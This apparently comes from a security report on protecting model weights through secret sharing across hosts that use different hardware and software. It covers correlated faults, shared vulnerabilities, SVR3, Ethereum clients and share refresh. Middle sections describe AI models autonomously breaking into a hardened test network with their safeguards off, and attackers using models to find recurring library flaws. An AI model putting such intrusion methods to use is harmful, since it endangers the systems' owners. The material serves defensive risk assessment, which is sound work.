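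Supporters of N-version programming, the practice of running several separately written versions of a program together, disputed the result. They objected that inexperienced students had written the programs without a prescribed development process and had tested them too little. Knight and Leveson had already answered part of this in their paper. All the programmers were graduate students or strong final-year students, and the program by the one with the most experience of such systems contained several of the common faults. Knight and Leveson also argued that the million tests corresponded to about twenty years of unusual events in real use. They accepted that the result might not extend to other programs, and said it did not mean the method never works.

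Almost twenty years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described the correlation of faults as a matter of debate in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how large the dependence is. In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude that several versions bring some improvement over one, but that they cannot be assumed to fail independently and the actual dependence is hard to measure. An assessor should therefore assume that a second library reduces the risk somewhat, but should never multiply the two failure rates to estimate the chance that both fail.

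### Flaws that operating systems share

Operating systems allow a more direct check, because public databases list which products each known vulnerability affects. *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011) examined about 15 years of entries for 11 operating systems in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). For several combinations of systems, few vulnerabilities affected more than one. Closely related systems, such as successive versions of Windows, shared more vulnerabilities. A 2014 follow-up extended the data to 18 years and reached a similar conclusion, but warned about how far the database can support it.

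Such counts could provide a starting value for β in this layer. If one operating system had 200 recorded remotely exploitable flaws and another shared 10 of them, the overlap would be 5%.

The figure is probably a minimum. An entry counts as shared only if someone has checked both products and recorded the result, and such records can be patchy, as the conflicting lists of makers affected by the 2025 MegaRAC flaw show. Unreported flaws are missing altogether. The early studies also cover a period before today's GPU servers. A builder who needs a GPU driver and an MPC library that work together may have little choice except Linux, and two Linux distributions would still share the same kernel.

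However small the overlap, one shared flaw is enough if neither host has fixed it.

### Versions written by language models

Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program, since three versions cost roughly three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started experimenting with producing many versions from one specification.

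Lower cost does not make the versions independent. If one model writes all of them, they come from a single population, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, and θ(*x*) is the proportion of that model's attempts that fail on input *x*. Generating more versions does not change which inputs are most likely to cause failures. Using models from different companies is closer to Littlewood and Miller's case, but these models were trained on much of the same public code and papers. If the unsafe shortcut that three threshold-signature libraries shared is common in that material, several models may reproduce it.

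If a model wrote a host's library, an attacker who knows or guesses which model it was can have it write a thousand more versions and look for the mistakes that recur. Those mistakes are the most likely to be in the real library. Attackers couldn't do this with a library written by a human team, because they couldn't hire a thousand copies of that team.

Builders, too, could repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment on a small, critical routine, such as the one that reads incoming messages. They would have several models write many versions each, run all the versions on the same hostile inputs, and count how often versions from the same model fail together and how often versions from different models do. A low count between two models would be direct evidence of a low covariance for that routine, at least for the kinds of input tested.

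### From accidental faults to attackers

All these experiments use random inputs. An attacker chooses the input and can reuse it once it works, so joint failure rates from random tests are misleading.

In Knight and Leveson's data, 36 of the 162 possible pairs of one Virginia version and one Irvine version (22%) failed together on at least one of the million tests. A random input made both versions in an average pair fail about 13 times in a million. But an attacker able to search for the right input would have found one for each of those 36 pairs.

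A patient attacker could defeat any pair of faulty versions by using a different input for each. Since 21 of the 27 versions failed at least once, about 60% of all possible pairs consist of two faulty versions.

These percentages describe wrong answers in short exercise programs. Few of those errors would have been security flaws in a real product, so the percentages cannot serve as estimates for an MPC library. The size of the gap still shows that random testing can make two versions seem almost never to fail together when an attacker could easily defeat both.

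Attackers also choose which components to study. An attacker who can study only one product thoroughly will gain more from studying L, which is at all three hosts, than a component found only at A. Attackers therefore have more reason to look for flaws in shared components, so a β estimated from accidental failures or old vulnerability counts will probably be too low.

Vogl cites an argument by Littlewood and Strigini that diversity can protect against intelligent adversaries as well as random errors. An attacker who cannot reuse one flaw has to find another, which takes time and skill. The less of these the attacker has, the more protection diversity gives.

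That scarcity affects all the hosts together, even if they have no component in common. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the attacker is highly capable and can compromise each host with a chance of 0.4. Otherwise the chance is only 0.025 per host. The average is still 0.1. Under 2-of-2 sharing, the chance of losing both shares is

0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 0.0325,

which is more than three times the 1% that the beta-factor model gives with β at zero. It is Eckhardt and Lee's formula again, with uncertainty about the attacker in place of difficult inputs. An assessor should therefore make separate estimates for a criminal group and for a well-funded state, rather than use one average *p* for both.

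### AI and the cost of separate attacks

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published evidence that this skill is becoming much less scarce. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke in without human help in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

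The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research. It had three separately administered groups of Windows machines, for office work, management and research. The models began on an attacking machine with network access but no passwords, and had to gain administrator control of the research group. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that they were given only this goal. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the services they found, and built or repaired their own tools.

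*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

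Several conditions affect how far the result applies to share holders.

| Condition in the test | What it means for a real host |
|---|---|
| AISI had switched off the models' safeguards | Ordinary users would meet refusals; an attacker with an unrestricted model would not |
| A router error let the models reach protected internal services directly | A correctly configured network would require an extra step |
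| Automated protection ran, but no person or AI responded to alerts | Active staff might stop an attack that takes 15 hours |
| Some Windows protections for stored credentials were off | With these protections on, the same goal might be harder |
| The software had no patches from September 2026 or later | Recent fixes might close some routes |
| The network was small and had no cloud services | Most companies' networks are quite different, with other weak points |

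The goal, obtaining an administrator's password hash, was also narrower than reading a 56-gigabyte share from an enclave and sending it out unnoticed. But AISI did not give the models a human expert to guide them, and says that better supporting software or a larger budget could improve their results.

The security company Irregular was more cautious about the earlier of the two models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score for evading detection barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Together, the two evaluations suggest that models have improved faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. Hosts that monitor their servers closely may therefore keep more of their protection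 than hosts that rely on being hard to break into.

There is also evidence from real attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen this rise since September. The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that AI was reducing their costs, partly because hacking software now works with cheap open models, which anyone can download. A well-maintained share holder is a harder target than the typical victim, so these incidents are better evidence of the falling cost of attacks than of the chance of losing a share.

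Restricting access to the strongest models may limit attackers for only a short time. AISI found that in 2025 open models trailed the leading ones by 6 to 10 months in its cyber tests, and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautions that this does not show how quickly open models will match the most recent advances. An owner whose hosts will hold shares for two years should still assume that, within that time, attackers may have unrestricted models as capable as today's strongest.

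Cheaper attacks weaken the protection that diversity gives. If three hosts have nothing in common, an attacker needs three separate intrusions. At AISI's median cost, the model usage for three would come to $504. Robbing three share holders could cost more, because their defences may be much stronger, but paying for the attempts is no longer a serious obstacle. Time may not be an obstacle either, because three attacks of about 15 hours each can run in parallel and finish within a day. Even if the shares are replaced every week, all three intrusions might happen between one replacement and the next.

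One model failed every time and two succeeded every time, so the outcome depended much more on the model than on luck. If an attacker's model can defeat one host's defences, it may well defeat another's, even though their software is different. The hosts' individual chances of compromise then rise together, as in the earlier example of the highly capable attacker.

AI can also raise the chance of a common cause. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Every host that runs Linux shared at least some of those flaws until it installed the fixes. AI tools also help defenders find and repair flaws, so they could raise or lower *p* in the long term. The immediate effect is likely to be bad for a host that is slow to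 install updates.

Suppose the owner has made the hosts so different that β is only 0.05, and AI then raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.3.

| Chance for each host | 2-of-2 | 3-of-3 | 2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| *p* = 0.3 | 9.5% | 3.8% | 20.9% |

Tripling *p* from 0.1 to 0.3 makes theft six or seven times as likely, because most of the risk now comes from separate attacks, whose probabilities multiply. Making the hosts even more different would barely help. Under 2-of-2 sharing, reducing β to zero would lower the chance of theft only from 9.5% to 9%, while returning *p* to 0.1 would lower it to 1.4%.

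A higher *p* also makes a third host more useful under 3-of-3 sharing. With β at 0.2 and *p* at 0.1, adding a third host reduces the chance of theft by about a fifth. With *p* at 0.3, it reduces the chance by more than a third, from 11.4% to 7.3%. But 6 of those 7.3 percentage points come from common causes, and adding more hosts can't reduce that part.

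## Choosing which parts to make different

Better security at each host makes separate attacks less likely but leaves the shared parts in place. It makes more sense to change a few of those parts, starting with the ones that expose the most shares, than to give every host a different product in every layer. Few owners could afford that, and much of the money would go on differences that barely slow an attacker down.

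### An order of choice

An owner should begin with any part whose compromise alone gives an attacker *k* shares, because one flaw there defeats the scheme. Among these, parts that an attacker can reach remotely come before parts that require local or physical access. If two parts are equally exposed, the cheaper one to change comes first. Once no single part gives an attacker *k* shares, the owner should rank pairs of parts in the same way.

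A host may be able to do without the shared part, or put it behind a barrier that the attacker has to break separately at each site. These changes are often cheaper than buying a different product. The table lists the parts shared by the three hosts compared earlier, along with EDK II and a maintenance contractor that works for all three.

| Shared part | Hosts | How an attacker reaches it | Cheapest useful change |
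|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance contractor | A, B, C | Remotely, through the contractor's accounts | A different contractor for each host |
| MPC library L | A, B, C | Remotely, from another host | A second library at C |
| EDK II | A, B, C | From the server, or over the network while it boots | Network boot off and a closed boot network |
| AMI's BMC firmware | A, B | Over the management network | A separate closed network at each host |
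| KVM | A, B | From inside a virtual machine | No other customers or services on the server |
| Nvidia GPU and driver | A, B | From a program on the server, or through an update | No other customers or services on the server |
| AMD processor | B, C | From a program on the server | No other customers or services on the server |

Under 3-of-3 sharing, the contractor, L and EDK II are the only parts whose compromise would alone be enough to steal all three shares. The earlier estimate put the yearly chance of a common compromise at 1% for L and 0.5% for the contractor. If one in five flaws in L can also be exploited in the second library, adding that library would lower the chance of theft by about 0.7 percentage points. Hiring separate contractors would lower it by almost 0.5 points at a small fraction of the cost, so the owner should do that first.

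EDK II can wait until after L because an attacker can reach it over the network only while a server is booting. Nearly every firmware supplier uses it, so blocking network access to it during boot is more realistic than replacing the code.

L is the hardest of the three to change, so most owners will have to rely on careful checking until a second library is available.

### A second library at host C

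Suppose a separate team has written a library, M, that can work with L, and host C adopts it. Leaving out EDK II and the contractor, as the original comparison did, gives these cut sets:

| | L at all three hosts | L at A and B, M at C |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3, one component | L | None |
| 3-of-3, two components | 13 pairs | 21 pairs |
| 2-of-3, one component | Nvidia, AMI, KVM, AMD, L | Nvidia, AMI, KVM, AMD, L |
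| 2-of-3, two components | 3 pairs | 4 pairs |

Under 3-of-3 sharing, no single component is enough any more, so the attacker always needs a second flaw. The number of pairs the attacker can choose from rises because pairs containing L did not count when L was sufficient alone. L now forms a pair with each of C's five components, and M forms three more with Nvidia, AMI and KVM.

Under 2-of-3 sharing, adding the second library, M, does not help. A and B still use L, so a flaw in L exposes two shares, which are enough to recover the secret. M also makes a new attack possible, because an attacker can combine a flaw in M with one in Intel's processor to get the shares at C and A.

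The list of pairs can guide the next purchase. Under 3-of-3, replacing C's AMD processor with one from a third maker would remove only one of the 21 pairs, Intel with AMD. In the other pairs that contain AMD, a flaw in the new processor would be just as useful to the attacker as the AMD flaw. Giving B management firmware that neither A nor C uses would remove four pairs, because a flaw in AMI's firmware would then expose only A. The owner could do this by choosing a different server model for B. Counting pairs treats all flaws as equally likely, so it can suggest which parts to change but cannot rank a remote flaw against a local one.

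If EDK II goes back on the list, compromising it alone is again enough to meet both thresholds. Using the second library then removes one of the two components that are each sufficient alone under 3-of-3, and the barriers around network boot matter more than any further difference in hardware.

The threshold *k* determines how many versions of a component each layer needs. If *k* or more hosts share a version, compromising that version alone is enough to expose *k* shares, so each version can appear at no more than *k* − 1 hosts. With *n* hosts, each layer needs at least *n*/(*k* − 1) versions, rounded up.

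| Scheme | Versions needed in each layer |
|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | 3 |
| 2-of-5 | 5 |

Vogl found that three to five versions of a whole stack is about the practical limit, so 2-of-5 is impractical for most builders. Even 2-of-3 requires three accelerator makers, three processor makers and three MPC libraries. The hosts in the example would therefore improve their security most by requiring all three shares instead of two, which takes no new products. However, they could no longer keep running when one host is down.

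### Signal's three enclaves

The closest precedent is Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3), which the messaging service Signal built so that users who lose their phones can recover an encryption key with a PIN. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how SVR3 divides the secret between three types of enclave, each on a different cloud: Intel's SGX at Microsoft, AMD's SEV-SNP at Google and Nitro at Amazon. The app contacts each cloud and combines the responses. An attacker who breaks two enclave types and their clouds still cannot rebuild the secret. The servers delete their material after a fixed number of PIN guesses, so nobody can try every PIN.

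Signal considered using separate organisations instead of separate enclaves but found that reliable ones are hard to find and expensive. One organisation therefore administers all three clouds, and the enclaves have to keep its own staff out.

A recovery takes 365 milliseconds on average. Connell and colleagues estimate that the servers cost $0.0025 per user per year, based on a test system for 10 million users that cost $2,110 a month. They estimate that the planned service, with room for over 500 million users, would cost $37,663 a month, or $0.0009 per user per year.

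The three enclaves are less independent than their brands suggest:

- All three run the same program, about 8,800 lines of C++. A flaw in how it handles users' requests could affect every cloud.
- In June 2024 the Nitro enclaves ran on Intel processors, as the SGX enclaves did. Amazon's own cards and hypervisor protect Nitro, and its enclaves have processor cores to themselves, so a flaw in SGX need not affect it. A more general Intel flaw might affect both.
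- Every user relies on Signal's app, which sees the PIN and the recovered key. A malicious version of the app could take both without attacking any enclave.

The design also assumes that vendors patch many flaws quickly enough that an attacker is unlikely to have usable flaws in all three enclaves between key changes. This looks optimistic, because the StackWarp flaw in AMD's enclaves remained unpublished for nearly ten months after researchers reported it. The TEE.fail and DDRop attacks later worked against both Intel's and AMD's enclaves, but they require physical access. Against an attacker with that access, combining Intel and AMD enclaves adds less protection than combining two unrelated designs would.

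Using different clouds took Signal extra work. To defend against an attacker who restores old memory contents, it needed a way to run short pieces of code without interruption. Connell and colleagues designed one for SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP but had none for Nitro. The way to check the software also differs by platform. According to Signal's *Secure Value Recovery Service v2/3*, anyone can rebuild the SGX and Nitro programs from source and compare the results. The SEV-SNP version is a whole virtual machine that does not rebuild identically, so a reviewer has to inspect the published image.

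SVR3's design would not be as cheap for model weights. The two differ more in computation than in memory. SVR3 does a short calculation when a user stores or recovers a key, whereas a language model uses billions of weights for every word it produces. SVR3's clouds also never exchange messages, so Signal did not have to make three kinds of machine cooperate on one calculation. SVR3's servers need about 256 bytes of memory per user, or about 128 gigabytes for 500 million users, which is little more than twice a single 56-gigabyte share.

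Signal deployed only part of the system. When the paper appeared in July 2024, an initial version of the system had reached millions of users and the full version was still being deployed. Signal's *Releases* show support for the production SVR3 enclaves in version 0.49.0 of its client library. On 31 January 2025, Signal deleted a disused field for SVR3 credentials from its server code. Beeper, a messaging company that maintains its own copy of the library, listed the change "Completely remove SVR3 support" in its *Releases* that March.

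Signal went back to the previous system, SVR2, which runs only on SGX. In July 2025 it added new SVR2 enclaves and an interface for another service, SVR-B, without specifying that service's hardware. The message backups that Signal introduced that September avoid the problem by having the user's phone create a 64-character recovery key that is never shared with Signal's servers (jimio, 2025, *Introducing Signal Secure Backups*).

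The release notes give no reason for removing SVR3, so the removal is not evidence that the design failed. But a builder who cites SVR3 as proof that diverse hosts are practical is relying on a partial deployment that lasted less than a year.

### Ethereum's clients

SVR3 used one program on three platforms, whereas the blockchain Ethereum uses separately written programs that must all reach the same result, on a much larger scale. Each computer in the network, called a node, runs an execution client to process transactions and a consensus client to agree on their order with other nodes. Independent teams write these clients from common specifications, in languages that include Go, Rust, Java and C#.

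Some nodes run validators, which put up money as a stake and vote on new blocks of transactions. A block becomes final, meaning practically irreversible, when validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for it. If more than a third of the stake depends on one client, a failure in that client can therefore stop blocks from becoming final. If more than two-thirds depends on it, a mistake in that client could lead the network to finalise the wrong result.

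In January 2024 a bug in the execution client Nethermind took about 8% of validators offline. The rest kept the network running, and Nethermind's developers fixed the bug within four hours. Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug* reports that 84% of validators were using another client, Geth, at the time. A similar failure in Geth would have stopped blocks from becoming final.

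Geth's position has since weakened. Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics* gave these shares in June 2026:

| Execution client | Share of nodes | Consensus client | Share of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geth | 39.5% | Lighthouse | 54.7% |
| Nethermind | 27.2% | Prysm | 21.3% |
| Reth | 14.6% | Teku | 9.3% |
| Besu | 11.5% | Nimbus | 6.3% |

Ethereum.org's page on *client diversity* lists Geth at 41% of nodes and Nethermind at 38%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 84%, because a single node can run thousands of validators or none. If stake is split similarly, though, a failure in either Geth or Lighthouse could still stop blocks from becoming final. Operators converge on a popular client even when they know the danger and have half a dozen to choose from.

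Validators may not switch clients even after an incident. Few did so after the Prysm client had an outage connected with Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade, according to a reader's reply to *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, a post on the Flashbots forum.

Using several clients makes more work for both developers and operators. Every client team has to implement each upgrade, and developers have abandoned at least three clients, Akula, EthereumJS and Lambda. *Six months of ethrex in production*, by LambdaClass, which develops one of the newer execution clients, quotes the operator RockLogic as running five execution clients and six consensus clients. Such an operator has eleven programs to update and monitor, compared with two for an operator that runs one client of each type.

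Ethereum is good evidence that separate teams can write compatible software from a detailed specification and maintain it for years. It is weaker evidence that using different software protects secrets. Ethereum nodes compare results, so a faulty client is soon noticed when it produces different results from the others. Comparing results would not detect a copied share, because the host still gives correct answers. Ethereum's transactions are also public, so a flaw in one client does not reveal a secret that the others are protecting.

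### Servers for private statistics

Prio, a protocol for private statistics, is closer to secret sharing of weights. Each user's device splits its data into shares for two servers, which compute totals without seeing any individual's data. Besides the Firefox deployment described earlier, Dauterman and colleagues describe Prio's use for COVID-19 exposure notifications on iPhones and Android phones, where the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) ran one server and the US National Institutes of Health ran the other.

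Different operators may run some of the same code. ISRG and the internet company Cloudflare later wrote their own servers, Janus and Daphne, which can work together because they follow the same standard protocol, one that grew out of Prio. Both teams used the programming language Rust and the same library, libprio-rs, for the central cryptography. A flaw in libprio-rs could therefore affect both servers, while a flaw in how Janus stores its data would probably not affect Daphne. An inventory that listed only the names of the servers would not show this shared dependency.

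Coordination takes up much of the effort. Because a second operator is hard to find, ISRG offered to be one, through a service named Divvi Up. Dauterman and colleagues also report that Meta, which runs a two-party computation with its advertisers, initially took months to connect each new one. These systems mostly add up short lists of numbers. The operators of two independent servers for a language model would have to agree on far more details.

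### Running one model on different accelerators

In the three-host example, C's accelerator comes from another maker, which may be the most expensive difference to achieve.

The arithmetic allows share holders to use different chips, because a sum or product of whole numbers modulo 2^64 has exactly one correct answer, whatever chip computes it and in whatever order. Models usually run on floating-point numbers instead, which keep a limited number of digits. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000. Adding 4 to 1,000 twice therefore gives 1,000, but adding 4 + 4 first and then adding the result to 1,000 gives 1,010. Two accelerators that add in different orders can produce slightly different results, which rarely matters in ordinary use.

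Rounding a share to single precision would ruin it, because single-precision numbers keep only 24 significant binary digits. Rounding a large 64-bit share this way can change it by up to 2^39. If 16 of the binary places are used for fractions, the reconstructed weight could then be wrong by about 8 million.

An accelerator's fastest circuits work on small numbers, so a library has to split each 64-bit number into pieces, multiply the pieces and put the results back together. With four 16-bit pieces, it needs only 10 of the 16 possible products, because the other six affect only bits beyond the 64th. With eight 8-bit pieces, it needs 36 of 64. The library must also avoid adding so many products that the accelerator can no longer hold the total exactly.

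| Circuit | Piece size | Multiplications per pair of numbers | Products it can safely add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-precision floating point | 16 bits | 10 | About 2 million |
| 8-bit whole numbers with 32-bit totals | 8 bits | 36 | About 33,000 |
| bfloat16, a short floating-point format, with single-precision totals | 8 bits | 36 | 258 |

A layer of a language model typically adds thousands of products for each result. A routine designed for 8-bit whole numbers could add them all in one go, but on bfloat16 circuits the same routine would start to round after 258 products. Each family of accelerators therefore needs its own routine and its own tests. Developers also have to rewrite the steps that generate masks and compare hidden numbers, and these steps gain little from circuits built for multiplication.

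The hosts work in step, so one slow routine delays them all. In Connell and colleagues' tests of SVR3, the AMD servers could handle about 3,300 recoveries a second, the Nitro servers 1,700 and the SGX servers 1,000. Since every recovery needs all three, the whole system can handle only about 1,000 a second. Ma and colleagues' system takes 11 seconds for a 64-token input, which could rise to as much as 33 if one host's accelerator took three times as long as the other's.

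A host could use an ordinary processor instead of an accelerator, but the two GPU studies mentioned earlier suggest that this would delay the other hosts far more.

Some developers run ordinary models on several kinds of accelerator. In September 2025, when Anthropic reported on its investigation into a decline in the quality of Claude's answers, it explained that it served Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, each of which needed its own optimisations. It traced the decline partly to faults on its TPU servers. A large developer can evidently support three platforms, although each brings its own bugs.

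This does not show that MPC runs on those platforms. In ordinary use, each group of servers holds the complete weights and answers requests by itself, using fast floating-point arithmetic. Under MPC, different accelerators would have to work together on the same request and produce exact 64-bit results at every step. All three MPC systems compared at the start ran on Nvidia GPUs. A builder who plans to use another maker's accelerator at C should first ask for a working test of the whole model.

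### When a difference makes things worse

A second library gives attackers more code to search for flaws. Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on the threshold. Suppose the yearly chance of a usable flaw is 1% for L and 5% for M, because M is newer and fewer people have checked it. Suppose also that an attacker has an 8% chance of compromising each host in some other way, and a 3% chance of compromising A and B together.

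If every holder uses L, a flaw in it exposes all the shares, so the chance of theft through the library is 1%. If C uses M instead, under 3-of-3 sharing, an attacker with a flaw in L must still get into C, through M or by another route, and has about a 13% chance of doing so. An attacker who gets into A and B by other means can also use a flaw in M to get into C. Together these routes give about a 0.3% chance of theft, if the two libraries have no flaws in common. Using M at C therefore makes theft less likely, even though M is five times as likely as L to be flawed.

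Under 2-of-3 sharing, M makes matters worse. A flaw in L still exposes A and B, so the original 1% remains. A flaw in M now exposes C, and the attacker then needs only one of the other two hosts. This adds about 0.5 percentage points. With a threshold of two, the attacker can choose the weakest pair of hosts, so one new and poorly checked stack can make the whole group less secure. A builder who wants 2-of-3 should make sure every host meets the same minimum standard before adding variety.

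Diversity can also make outages more frequent. Suppose each library has a bug that stops the hosts running that library once a year. If all three hosts run L, the service stops once a year. If C runs M instead, the service stops twice a year under 3-of-3 sharing, which needs every host. Under 2-of-3 sharing, three different libraries would keep the service running through any one of these failures, provided that the protocol can continue with two hosts. Diversity therefore helps availability more under 2-of-3 sharing, but that arrangement also needs more versions to protect secrecy, three rather than two.

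For model weights, secrecy should usually come before availability. Signal made the same choice for its users' keys: "We'll happily discard every secret in the system rather than expose one". This was acceptable because users' phones normally still had the secret. The owner of a model can keep the original weights offline and issue new shares after a failure, so they can recover from losing a share, though it takes time. An owner who cannot accept the outages can put spare servers at each host, as long as they count each one in the inventory as another place where the share could be stolen.

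The shortage of real alternatives, such as different makers of enclaves, is harder to overcome. If the scheme requires all the shares, two versions in each layer are still enough to prevent any single component from exposing every share, however many hosts there are. But the attacker then needs only two flaws in any one layer, even with ten hosts, so adding hosts adds little protection unless they use new versions.

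Some layers do not offer two good choices. Builders may find only one MPC library that is fast enough, and most boot firmware contains EDK II. In these layers, buying a different brand can cost money without removing the shared code. The owner should instead spend that money on checking the shared code and restricting who can reach it, and should still list it as a single component that can expose every share.

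## Keeping the hosts independent and responding to a shared flaw

If the shares never change, an attacker can collect them one at a time. A share stolen from host A in March can be combined with one stolen from host B in October, even if A's staff found and removed the intruder in between. Running different hardware and software at each host then only means that the attacker must find several flaws over the life of the model, which may be years. The attacker needs working flaws at *k* hosts at about the same time only if the hosts keep replacing their shares.

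### Refreshing the shares

Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues describe a way to replace shares regularly without assembling the secret in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995). They divide time into periods, such as a day or a week. At the start of each period, the hosts turn their shares into new random shares of the same secret and erase the old ones. For a secret that has to last five years, a weekly refresh cuts the time an attacker has to reach *k* hosts from five years to one week.

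With two hosts, one adds a random mask to its share and the other subtracts the same mask. In the earlier example, A holds 201 and B holds 60, which add up to the weight, 5 (modulo 256). If the mask is 100, A's new share is 45 and B's is 216, which also add up to 5. An attacker who combines A's old share with B's new one gets 201 + 216 = 161, which is the weight minus the mask and reveals nothing about the weight. Both hosts then erase the mask and their old shares.

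In a 2-of-3 scheme, the hosts add a random line whose value at *x* = 0 is zero, so the secret stays the same. The earlier line 6 + 9*x* (modulo 11) gave the shares 4, 2 and 0. Adding 3*x* turns them into 7, 8 and 9, which lie on the line 6 + *x*. The added line is the sum of random lines, one from each host, so one faulty random number generator does not make it predictable to an outsider.

An intruder who is inside a host during the refresh can see the mask, so Herzberg and colleagues count that host as compromised in the periods both before and after the refresh. With a weekly refresh, an intruder at B on the day of the refresh can use a share stolen from A in the week before or the week after. If the intruder stays at B through every refresh, a share stolen from A in March is still useful in October.

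Refresh therefore works only if the hosts also remove intruders. The 1995 protocol relies on a restart to do this once someone has detected the attack. But a restart does not remove altered firmware, so each host should check its firmware measurements before it takes part in a refresh.

The mask is as large as the share, so hosts may prefer to exchange a 32-byte seed and generate the mask from it. If the seed survives in a log, a backup or a crash report, anyone who finds it can regenerate the mask and update an old stolen share. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited*, by Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, notes that the original 1991 model of such attacks rules this out by assuming that an attacker cannot predict or reconstruct the random numbers a host used while it was free of intruders.

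An attacker who has stolen a host's private key may also be able to decrypt the mask sent between hosts. In the 1995 protocol, each host therefore generates a new key before every refresh and signs it with the old one. An intruder with the old key can announce a false new key in the host's name, but the other hosts then receive two signed announcements and can detect the attack.

Erasure is the hardest part to check, because a host cannot prove that it has no copy of its old share. Backups and spare servers may still contain a copy, and a solid-state drive often writes new data to a different location and leaves the old data readable for a time. It is safer to encrypt the stored share under a different key in each period and destroy that key when the period ends.

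The full protocol also needs a majority of honest hosts to protect the secret from destruction as well as theft. A 2-of-3 scheme meets this condition if only one host is compromised. A 3-of-3 scheme is meant to keep its secret even when two hosts are compromised, which leaves no honest majority. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) addresses refresh with a dishonest majority. Simple masking still keeps the secret if the hosts follow the protocol, but a malicious host could ruin the model by adding a mask that nobody subtracts. An owner who has kept the original weights offline can recover from that. Running a few test prompts before the hosts erase their old shares would reveal most such damage.

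Refreshing the shares nightly is realistic even for a model with a trillion weights. At 64 bits per weight, each host stores 8 terabytes, which it can write in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabytes a second. If twenty servers divide the share and each writes at that speed, the write takes 40 seconds. Sending a full mask over a 100-gigabit link takes about 11 minutes.

For a share of this size, a thief would have to send out about 13 megabytes a second from each host if the shares were refreshed weekly, and 93 megabytes a second if they were refreshed daily.

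### How fast the hosts repair flaws

Like Signal's SVR3, a deployment with refresh relies on attackers rarely having usable flaws at enough hosts at once. The longer each flaw stays open, the more often attackers will have them. Suppose each host has two usable flaws a year, at times unrelated to those at the other hosts. If each flaw stays open for 60 days, a host is vulnerable for 120 days a year, or 33% of the time. Two independent hosts are then both vulnerable about 11% of the time (0.33 × 0.33).

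| Time to repair each flaw | One host | Both of two hosts | All of three hosts | At least two of three hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 33% | 11% | 3.6% | 25% |
| 15 days | 8% | 0.7% | 0.06% | 1.9% |

Repairing flaws four times as fast makes joint exposure sixteen times as rare with two hosts and sixty-four times as rare with three.

A patient attacker, however, needs only one moment when both hosts are open. The chance that a window at A overlaps one at B during the year is roughly 80% with 60-day windows and about 30% with 15-day windows. Without refresh, an attacker who can use every flaw is certain to get both shares within the year, because the windows don't have to overlap. These figures overstate the risk by assuming that the attacker has a working method for every flaw, but understate it by leaving out shared flaws, which open both hosts together.

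A share stolen just before a repair stays useful until the next refresh, so hosts should refresh right after an important repair instead of waiting for the scheduled day.

Fifteen days is ambitious when the repair involves firmware. A fix for an AMD processor may arrive first as microcode or firmware for the security co-processor, and later as platform firmware, which each server maker builds into its own update. The Hacker News gives the dates for the Mior and Skyfall attacks. AMD's bulletins *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* and *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* (2026) give dates for Fabricked and StackWarp.

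| Attack | First component fix | Publication | Platform firmware from AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp, on embedded EPYC 9004 chips | 31 October 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 2 February 2026 |
| Fabricked, on EPYC 9005 server chips | None listed separately | April 2026 | 26 November 2025 |
| Skyfall | 12 August 2026 | November 2026 | Planned for November 2026 |
| Mior | 12 August 2026 | November 2026 | Planned for December 2026 |

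A diligent host had more than four months to install the fix for Fabricked before the attack became public. For Mior, AMD planned to deliver the platform firmware at least 111 days after the first component fix and more than two weeks after publication. A host that depends on its server maker for the update could not have ended its exposure in fifteen days, however good its staff. Until the update arrives, an owner should treat such a host as if it had no enclave.

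Four of these attacks became public within eleven months, so an estimate of two flaws a year may be too low for a host that relies on AMD's enclaves. With four separate flaws a year at each of two hosts, 60-day windows would leave both vulnerable at once 43% of the time, and 15-day windows just under 3%.

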